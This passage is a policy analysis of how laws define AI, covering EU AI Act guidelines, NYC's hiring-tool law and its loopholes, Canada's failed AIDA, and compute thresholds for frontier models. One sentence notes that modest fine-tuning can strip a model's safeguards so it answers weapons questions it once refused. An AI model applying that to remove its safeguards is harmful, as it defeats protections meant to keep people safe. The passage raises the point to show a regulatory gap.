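The first group contains systems that improve or speed up established mathematical methods. The Commission's examples include machine learning that approximates the behaviour of clouds in a physics-based weather simulation, and software that allocates a satellite's bandwidth. For the EU, this largely resolves Mitchell's complaint about weather forecasts. A neural network that learned to forecast entirely from past weather records would presumably still count as AI.

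The second group, basic data processing, covers databases that sort or filter records, ordinary spreadsheet software, and charts that summarise sales without recommending anything. The third is classical heuristics. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, which looks ahead by assuming that each player will choose the best available move. The fourth is simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

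The Commission's exclusion of the chess program is hard to defend. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that enable inference, and minimax is a search method. A chess program combines the rules of the game to find moves that nobody wrote down, much as an expert system combines medical rules. The Commission notes that heuristic programs may adapt less well than systems that learn from data, but expert systems have the same weakness.

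Its treatment of regression creates a similar difficulty. The guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression methods" when describing the first excluded group, but they also use spam detection as an example of AI. The spam filter among the test cases may be both, since logistic regression is a common way to convert its total of word weights into a probability. The formula is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

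where s is the total and e is about 2.718. If a message contains one word with a weight of 1.5 and another with a weight of −0.7, then s is 0.8 and the probability of junk is about 69 per cent.

One solution is to read the exclusion as covering only systems that speed up or approximate regression, not systems that use it to classify messages. The Commission's wording allows this reading but doesn't require it. A bank that uses logistic regression to decide who gets a loan faces the same uncertainty, and its decisions affect people more than sorting messages does.

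The Commission treats many years of established use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing. This comes close to writing the AI effect into law. Least squares regression easily meets this criterion, but today's neural networks will too if they stay in use long enough. Familiarity is also a poor guide to risk, since an old method can lead to loan refusals as unfair as those from a new one.

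Under its rule about simple predictions, the Commission excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system uses machine learning. Suppose a bakery sells 40 loaves a day on average, and predicting 40 every day gives an average error of 6 loaves. A neural network that also has an average error of 6 would be outside the definition. If its developers reduced the error to 3, it would become an AI system. The OECD left out the performance measure, but the Commission uses performance for a different purpose, to help decide whether a system is AI. A developer may have to test a product against a simple average to find out whether the Act applies.

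These inconsistencies have limited effects because being an AI system is only the first condition for regulation. The Act mainly regulates certain uses, and the Commission expects it to impose no requirements on the "vast majority" of systems that meet the definition.

### The test cases under four definitions

The table applies the US and OECD definitions literally, and reads the EU's with the help of the guidelines.

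| Test case | Section 238(g), 2018 | US act of 2020 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Arguable if electronic | No |
| Spreadsheet regression | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Tool-using language model | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The guidelines don't mention thermostats, but one controlled by a metal strip would fail the first element because it doesn't compute. An electronic thermostat with a fixed rule would meet that element, but it doesn't infer how to control the heating because its programmer has already decided that. A thermostat that learned a household's habits and set its own schedule could qualify as an AI system.

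Whether a spreadsheet that fits a line to data counts as an AI system depends more on the Commission's guidelines than on the text of the EU AI Act. Fitting a line to data matches recital 12's description of inference quite well, but the Commission excludes it because the method is basic and well established. That reason doesn't appear in Article 3(1), so the Court of Justice could disagree.

The chatbot is easier to classify under the EU definition than under the textbook one, because Article 3(1) lists "content" as an output and counts effects on virtual environments. The guidelines also list language models trained to predict the next fragment of text as an example of machine learning. The tool-using system qualifies for the same reasons, and some of its outputs are decisions because the surrounding software carries them out without waiting for a person. The EU definition therefore covers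 AI agents without a separate category for them.

### Laws that compare machines with people

Other laws still define AI by comparing it with people, which the OECD avoided. Luccioni and LaCroix observe that many legal texts describe AI as software that simulates human-like cognitive functions. They add that legislators keep this wording vague on purpose so that it will still apply as the technology changes. The table compares two laws of this kind with two that follow the OECD.

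| Law | Definition, in outline | Compares AI with people? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI is the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language | Yes |
| Kazakhstan's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since January 2026 | AI is the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results comparable to, or better than, those of people | Yes |
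| Council of Europe framework convention on AI, open for signature since 2024 | An AI system infers how to generate outputs, in almost the same words as the OECD's 2023 definition | No |
| Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 | An AI system infers how to generate outputs, with no mention of autonomy or adaptiveness | No |

South Korea uses both approaches. Its law first defines AI by human abilities, then defines an AI system as one based on AI that infers outputs with varying levels of autonomy and adaptability. The second definition resembles the OECD's, but it applies only to systems that meet the first. Whether a spam filter qualifies therefore depends on whether adding up the weights of words counts as judgement, which no one can determine from the developer's technical documents.

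Kazakhstan's definition also sets a standard of performance. A chatbot that writes fluently but gives much worse legal advice than a person would might not count as AI when it gives that advice, even though bad advice is a good reason to regulate it. The European expert group's phrase "the best action(s)" had the same defect. A court would probably still count the chatbot as AI by considering what it can do in general.

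Colorado's AI act defines AI very broadly but lists exceptions. Rumman Chowdhury, writing in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, reads the definition as covering rule-based and statistical systems as well as machine learning. The act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit. Legislators postponed these duties, which had not taken effect by March 2026. The act exempts calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and spam filters from the high-risk category unless they contribute to such a decision. Someone who used a spreadsheet's trend line to estimate the price of a house would have no duties under the act, but a landlord who used a spreadsheet to choose tenants could lose the exemption.

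## What happens when a legal definition is too broad or too narrow?

The definitions in a statute determine who has duties under it. Companies therefore have a reason to stay just outside those definitions, and lawyers can argue over whether they cover a product near the boundary. Sun and colleagues describe two such disputes. In one, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the app rather than the underlying model, because other parts of the app had drawn out the obscene replies.

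The other dispute involved Clearview AI, an American company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators said the system violated people's privacy, Clearview replied that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of numerical descriptions of faces. The company can still operate in most of the United States, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Those outcomes depended mainly on differences in privacy law, but any company can try Clearview's argument by dividing its product into parts and saying that the law applies to a different part.

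### Six requirements

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) draws six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law and judges existing definitions of AI by them. EU treaties forbid the Union to do more than its objectives require, which counts against over-inclusive definitions. The EU's Court of Justice requires that people be able to find out exactly what their obligations are. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.

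| Requirement | What it demands | Do definitions of AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that don't need regulating | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Covers every case that does | No |
| Precise | Gives a clear answer in each case | No |
| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Debatable |
| Practicable | People can apply it with little effort, using information they normally have | Debatable |
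| Flexible | Survives technical progress | Yes |

Schuett admits that these judgments are subjective, but he gives good reasons for most of them. A definition based on achieving goals includes game-playing programs, which need no regulation, and could exclude a self-driving car that needs a lot of regulation because it can't reliably recognise pedestrians. The textbook's rational agent is imprecise as a legal category because nobody has specified how often a system must choose the best action to count as rational.

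One objection is that courts interpret vague words all the time. Schuett answers that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is an extreme case. He adds that leaving the problem to judges passes it on without solving it. It also delays the answer, and a company has to decide whether to pay for an audit long before any court has ruled.

### Regulating uses instead of AI

Schuett concludes that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set the scope of a law, but should start from the risk they want to reduce and define its main causes. He sorts these causes into technical approaches, applications and capabilities. His example of a definition that combines them is "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Supervised learning means learning from examples that come with the right answers.

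Capabilities can distinguish systems that a definition of AI would treat alike. Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds someone of friends' birthdays with one that can buy things. The chatbot and the tool-using language model among the test cases differ in the same way. But a capability is rarely enough on its own, since a vending machine and an industrial robot can both move physical objects.

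The technical approach is the weakest of the three elements. A facial recognition system trained without labelled examples could still lead the police to arrest the wrong person. Schuett suggests that a recruiting system using a simple statistical method poses less risk than one using supervised learning. But by his definition, fitting a line to past data is supervised learning, so the spreadsheet's regression would count as the riskier method. Applications are a better basis for a rule because an employer who rejects someone unfairly does the same harm with either method.

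The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) similarly argues that the popular division of AI into "traditional", "generative" and "agentic" types helps the public understand the technology but leaves out risk and impact.

The main argument for a general definition is that a list of uses covers only the ones legislators have thought of. A chatbot's uses are also hard to list, because it can give medical advice to one person and write a reference for another. Schuett concedes that specific applications are less helpful for defining the scope of rules on artificial general intelligence. For those rules, he would rely more on capabilities, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

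Britain has relied largely on laws that were not written for AI, and a parliamentary committee found gaps in them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the legal position as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none coordinates the others, so people may have no redress. The committee heard about systems that profile prisoners and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It wants a dedicated AI statute and a new regulator.

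This is good evidence for a general statute, but not for giving every AI system the same duties. The committee itself would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk. A law can combine both approaches, as the EU's AI Act does, by defining AI broadly but attaching most duties to certain uses. A broad definition does little harm in such a law, as long as the list of uses is clear.

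### What experts and officials call AI

A definition also has to work for the officials who apply it, who may not mean the same thing by "AI" as researchers do. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups by surveying researchers and analysing 40 policy documents that governments, companies and other organisations had published since 2017. The survey took place in May and July 2019, with participants recruited mainly through mailing lists.

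In the first survey, 98 researchers rated whether six technologies were based on AI. The figures below are the shares who at least somewhat agreed.

| Technology | Researchers who called it AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares faces with police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
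| Binoculars | 0% |

Only the Roomba divided them substantially. This is slight evidence against Schuett's view that "AI" is extremely vague, although binoculars were an easy case.

Researchers and policy documents differed more over definitions, which Krafft and colleagues sorted using Russell and Norvig's table. Only 18 researchers in the first survey wrote their own definition, and 72 per cent of those definitions measured machines against an ideal of rationality. The second survey asked 86 researchers to choose among four sample definitions, and 65 per cent chose one based on rationality. By contrast, 57 per cent of the definitions in the policy documents compared machines with people. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

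Krafft and colleagues worry that defining AI by comparison with people draws attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. Their surveys don't establish this, because the researchers didn't ask anyone to apply the definitions. A definition that mentions perception could cover a system already in use, such as a number plate reader, because reading a plate takes human-like perception. The worry is also outdated, since chatbots now do much of what those definitions describe.

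Krafft and colleagues cite earlier research on city governments, which found that municipal employees did not regard license plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI. If a city had told those employees to report every "AI system" they used, they would probably have left out these surveillance tools, which most researchers would include. Krafft and colleagues therefore want a definition that covers present and future systems, that non-experts can understand, and that officials can use for reporting and oversight. They think the OECD's 2019 wording meets all three conditions.

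### Too broad: Bayesian statistics and the Canadian bill

The EU's draft AI Act of 2021 listed statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation, which updates the probability of a hypothesis as new evidence arrives, among its AI techniques. One critic implied that the law would apply to any use of Bayesian statistics. Schuett called this a misreading. The draft also listed high-risk applications and placed almost no requirements on systems outside that list. A scientist who used Bayesian methods to estimate the size of a fish population would have been using "AI" under the draft's definition, but would have had to do little or nothing to comply.

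Schuett was right about the duties, but the critics had some reason to object to the definition, because a company would still have had to check every statistical tool against the list of applications. The member states later removed statistics from the definition. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that some scholars have criticised the Act's definition as too broad, but defends its breadth because it can cover many kinds of tools, including generative ones.

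Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, defined an AI system broadly, without a list of uses. The definition, quoted in *Planned Obsolescence* by the Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC, covered systems that processed "data related to human activities" at least partly autonomously, using a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning "or another technique", to produce content, decisions, recommendations or predictions.

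The words "or another technique" made the definition too broad, because any method could qualify and the list of techniques became almost pointless. A spreadsheet that predicted house prices would probably have counted. The same sentence was also too narrow, because its phrase about human activities might have excluded software that controlled a chemical plant using only temperatures and pressures, although a failure of that software could kill people.

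Most of AIDA's duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, which could have narrowed the law's reach, but the bill did not define them. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, explains that the cabinet would have defined them later by regulation, along with many other important terms. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) complained that the bill left everything of substance about its scope for private companies to future regulations. The government wanted an "agile" law that could keep up with technology. Scassa replied that agility comes from how regulators work, not from moving definitions out of a statute. She also criticised the lack of public consultation and recommended scrapping the bill.

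By November 2023 the government had largely accepted the complaint about clarity. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the responsible minister wrote that the most consistent request had been for "more clarity in the Bill". The amendments that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) set out would have defined high-impact systems by seven classes of use:

- decisions about employment;
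- decisions about whether, how and at what price to provide services to people;
- the use of biometric data to identify people or assess their behaviour or state of mind;
- moderating and ranking online content;
- health care and emergency services, except for medical devices that other rules already covered;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies;
- police work.

The government could have changed the list by regulation, after considering how severe and widespread the harm might be. The amendments also replaced the list of techniques with the idea of inference, following the OECD. Together these changes met many of Schuett's requirements, but they came 17 months after the bill.

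AIDA never became law. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI governance, reports that Bill C-27 died in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau resigned. The end of the session was the immediate cause, but the definition probably contributed by using up time, since legislators could not assess the bill's effects without knowing which systems it covered. Other problems may have mattered as much. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* attributes the failure to a lack of consultation and a mismatch with the rules of Canada's trading partners, including their definitions of high-risk systems.

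Canada's Bill C-36, a privacy bill introduced in June 2026, has a narrower scope. It would define an "automated decision system" and require companies to disclose and explain decisions that have a "legal or similarly significant effect".

### Too narrow: New York's hiring law

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

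The law covers a tool only if it comes from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" and the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law lists spreadsheets and junk email filters, two of the six test cases, as examples of tools it excludes, as long as they neither support such decisions nor materially affect people.

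The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then wrote rules to interpret the law. It limited "substantially assist or replace" to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

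The rule covers much less than the ordinary meaning of "assist". A score that counts for 40 per cent of a hiring decision assists that decision, but the rule doesn't cover the score if an interview counts for the other 60 per cent.

DCWP widened the definition in another respect. According to Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, an earlier draft covered a technique only if its developers had refined it with separate training and testing data or a similar check. The final rules dropped that condition. A computer must still help choose the inputs and their weights, so a regression qualifies but a points system whose weights a manager chose doesn't.

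*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did after enforcement began in July 2023. That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use a hiring tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool was outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it chose not to publish. It might have notified candidates by email instead of on its website, or posted the documents where the students couldn't find them. Because of this uncertainty, which the researchers call "null compliance", they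 could not tell how many employers were required to comply.

Employers' answers suggest that the definition mattered. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the tool was not covered. But 26 replies are too few to represent the city, and the sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates.

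The published audits may also be unrepresentative. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. In the city's example, a tool selects 48 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women, so the ratio for women is about 0.98. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for audits and not published them.

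Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later gathered all the public audits they knew of and had found 44 reports by early November 2024. That is still a small number for a city of New York's size, but we can't tell from it how many employers had to publish one.

Weak enforcement is another explanation for the low numbers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. DCWP had testified that it had not received many complaints,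 but that is weak evidence of compliance if most calls don't reach it.

The Comptroller's audit supports the view that enforcement was poor, but doesn't show how much the definition contributed. Problems in published documents can't show how many employers wrongly decided they had nothing to publish. To find that out, someone would have to inspect the hiring tools of companies that say they are exempt.

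### Redesigning a hiring tool

Lawyers have openly described the easiest way to avoid the New York law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly say the law does not cover them if human managers play the predominant role. An employer can meet this condition on paper without changing much in practice.

Suppose a company ranks candidates by a total in which a machine's score has a weight of 40 per cent and an interview mark has a weight of 60 per cent, both out of ten. The interviewers give everyone a 7 or an 8, while the machine's scores range from 2 to 9. The interview can then change a candidate's total by at most 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, but the machine's score can change it by up to 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The machine's score largely determines who gets the job, but under a literal reading of the rule, the law does not cover the machine because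 the interview has more weight.

The company could also change how the tool works or what it reports. Each change in the table might take the tool outside the New York rules, and each has a possible remedy.

| Change | Why the rules might no longer apply | Wording that would still cover the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A manager copies the machine's weights into a fixed points system | The company can say that a person chose the weights | Any score or ranking of candidates, however the company produced it |
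| The machine's score gets slightly less weight than the interview | It no longer outweighs every other criterion | Any score that can affect who advances |
| The tool gives two scores worth 30 per cent each, and the interview counts for 40 per cent | Neither score outweighs the interview | All automated scores, counted together |

The city's definition includes recommendations, so the company could not avoid the law by calling the score "advice," as it could if the law covered only automated decisions.

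*Null Compliance* recommends basing the definition on the tool's purpose. The law would cover any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, regardless of its design or what the employer claims about its use. Candidates assessed by the same tool at different companies would then have the same protection. At present, their protection can depend on how each company describes its internal procedure.

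A purpose-based definition can be too broad. It would cover a spreadsheet that a café owner uses to add up marks for three job applicants, where requiring an annual independent audit would be absurd. Legislators could set lighter duties for employers with few applicants, which is better than excluding spreadsheets from the definition, since large companies can use them too. A purpose-based definition would also remove an incentive in the present rules, which let employers avoid an audit by relying less on automated scores. That incentive is worth keeping only if employers actually rely on the scores less, which nobody outside the company can currently check.

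The state bills that Fisher Phillips describes would let candidates sue employers and the tools' developers and vendors. This would give people outside the city government a way to test an employer's claim to be exempt. *Null Compliance* also recommends a common public repository for audits. The city could go further and require employers that use any scoring tool to file a short explanation of why they consider it exempt. Researchers could then distinguish companies that have no such tool from those that have decided the law doesn't apply to theirs.

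## How do laws single out the most capable models?

Laws that regulate particular uses of AI, such as New York City's law on hiring, work less well for a large language model, because thousands of companies can build different products on it. Legislators therefore added a second kind of definition, which covers broad and powerful models regardless of how they will be used. These aren't definitions of AGI, since a model can meet one without matching human performance at any task.

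The new definitions apply to models because the company that trains a model usually knows best what data went into it and can do most to change its behaviour. Some of the harms that worry legislators can also occur without a finished product. California's law covers the theft of a model's parameters if someone is hurt as a result, and the risks of a model that its developer uses only internally. In the EU, a developer's duties begin when it starts the main training run, months before a chatbot is ready to inspect.

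### Two thresholds in the EU

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its developer sells it. The Act puts no number on "competently" or "wide range". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier working paper had suggested 10^22 FLOP.

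The 10^23 threshold is only a guide. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model above it is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or sharpen images, while a model below it may still qualify if it is general enough. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, summarise their training data and adopt a copyright policy.

A stricter category covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against intruders and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. The developer can use evidence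 such as benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most capable, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also put a model in the category on its own initiative.

Developers have to estimate their compute to within 30 per cent, so a developer whose estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP can't be sure that it is under the systemic-risk threshold. The total counted towards that threshold includes compute used to generate artificial training data, even data the developer later throws away, but not failed experiments.

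### Three American states, one definition

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. A developer who uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, although neither stage alone would exceed the threshold.

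Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it in response to the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

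New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a different definition, which combined the 10^26-operation threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. It counted developers as large if they had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 replaced these tests, and the current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

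Illinois uses the same two numbers in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California's law has been in force since January 2026. The other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms, but Illinois doesn't require safety frameworks or independent audits until 2028.

### Working out which models qualify

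Developers can estimate the compute needed to train a language model before they start:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six, so C ≈ 6ND.

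The table applies this formula to four models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. It assumes that all four generate text and can do a wide range of tasks.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose line, 10^23 | EU systemic-risk line, 10^25 | US state frontier line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.0 × 10^22 | Just below | Below | Below |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
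| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Above |

The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model has the EU's basic duties. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has the EU's strictest duties but none under the three state laws, whatever its revenue. It would have to train a model of that size on about 42 trillion tokens to produce a frontier model.

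Of the six test cases, only the chatbot and the tool-using system could contain a frontier model. If both contain the same model, the thresholds apply to them in the same way.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

The duties attach to the model, so it matters what the model includes. In a March 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues define a model as only trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. They count an element of a chatbot as part of the model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

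| Element | Part of the model? |
|---|---|
| The original trained parameters | Yes |
| An adapter, a small set of extra parameters that fine-tuning adds | Yes |
| The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | No, it is text |
| A database of documents that the chatbot searches | No, it is data |
| The temperature, which controls how random the output is | No, it is a setting |
| A filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers | Only in some cases, if it has trained parameters |

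It is hard to say whether a filter is part of the model or a separate component of the system. Sun and colleagues allow that a trained filter can be part of the model, but elsewhere they treat output filters as system components without making an exception for trained ones. A better test is their rule that trained parts belong to a single model if they jointly produce one output and can't do so separately. A filter can do its job alone, so a trained one is best classified as a second model inside the same system.

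Companies often sell the whole package as a "model". OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, as its products came to include more than the bare model. Sun and colleagues argue that the label should make no legal difference, and that a company selling a package that contains a model should keep the duties of a model provider. Statutes in California and New York also blur the distinction by defining an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs, which is close to the OECD's definition of an AI *system*. Only the later references to training show that the term refers to the trained component.

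The boundary most often decides who is responsible when a company fine-tunes an existing model. If a company downloads the 400-billion-parameter model and trains it further on one billion tokens of its own text, the training takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP by the formula. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the change took more than a third of the original training compute, which here is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company used one five-thousandth of that threshold, so the original developer remains the only provider of the model.

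If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. If it had rewritten only the system prompt and left the parameters unchanged, it would not have modified a model under Sun and colleagues' definition. It could still be responsible for the resulting system, as the developers of AlienChat were.

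The one-third rule is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of fine-tuning rather than its effect. Sun and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, while a lot may change its behaviour only slightly. A company could use its billion tokens to train the model to answer questions about weapons that it previously refused, and stay far below the threshold. The Commission has some room to intervene because the test is only indicative, but the company would reasonably expect from the guidelines that it had no duties as a model provider.

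The state laws probably leave this company out too, even if it fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies which only host others' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. Illinois's shorter definition doesn't specify whose compute counts, and its total includes the original training run, so a lawyer could argue that fine-tuning someone else's frontier model makes a company a frontier developer. Legislators are unlikely to have intended that, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' thresholds "materially identical".

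### How well does compute measure capability?

Legislators chose training compute because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models and the number is convenient to use. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. Under the law, the definitions should provide a simple test that lets developers find out before training whether they will be covered and lets other people verify the result.

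Compute does very well on the first two but less well on verification, since companies rarely publish their training details. An outsider who knows what hardware was used can still estimate the compute, and the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the model's architecture. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. This is almost the same as the formula's result for the 400-billion-parameter model.

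The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued in its August 2026 article *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the thresholds have no strong technical basis. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10^26 figure when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the figure by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, written after Illinois passed its law, still counted only a handful.

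Whether 200 models would be too many depends on the law's purpose. If it is meant to follow the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as they advance. But if it is meant to prevent mass casualties, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still just as dangerous when 199 others can do the same. California's legislature had both purposes in mind. It wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems, but also found that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and could need further legislation.

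The threshold can also miss capable models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the 2-trillion-parameter model in the table generates 2 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The second training run takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every line in the table, although the small model may gain much of the large one's ability. The EU's systemic-risk total would also include the compute used to generate the text, about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the small model would still fall under 10^25. New York's original act covered distilled models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves them out.

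The Center for Data Innovation also mentions quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. These are weaker examples because both start with the large model's parameters, and California counts the original training run when a developer modifies its own earlier model. A developer would therefore have trouble arguing that quantizing a frontier model takes it out of that category.

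Training compute also doesn't include the computation a model does while answering. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem by producing more text before it replies, and each token of that text takes about two operations per parameter. In ARC Prize's standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high at maximum reasoning effort as at low effort, with the same training compute.

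Better training methods reduce the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement fell to a third each year, a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train this year could be matched next year by one that took 4 × 10^25, which would no longer count as a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate is based on the price of using models, which also depends on chips and competition, so legislators can't use it to determine how quickly to lower a threshold for training.

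### Other ways to draw the line

The most direct alternative is to define the category by what models can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. A distilled model that could plan a cyberattack would then qualify even if it took little compute to train. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, instead copies California's definition.

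The main objection to a capability definition is that it does badly on California's three criteria. A developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, so it wouldn't know in time whether it needed a safety framework or stronger protection for the parameters. Small developers, which the think tank wants to spare, would have to pay for tests to prove the law didn't cover them. The result would also depend on how the tester ran the model. If the law set the line at 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would be over it in one harness and under it in the other. A company that wanted a low score would therefore have a reason not to look for a better harness.

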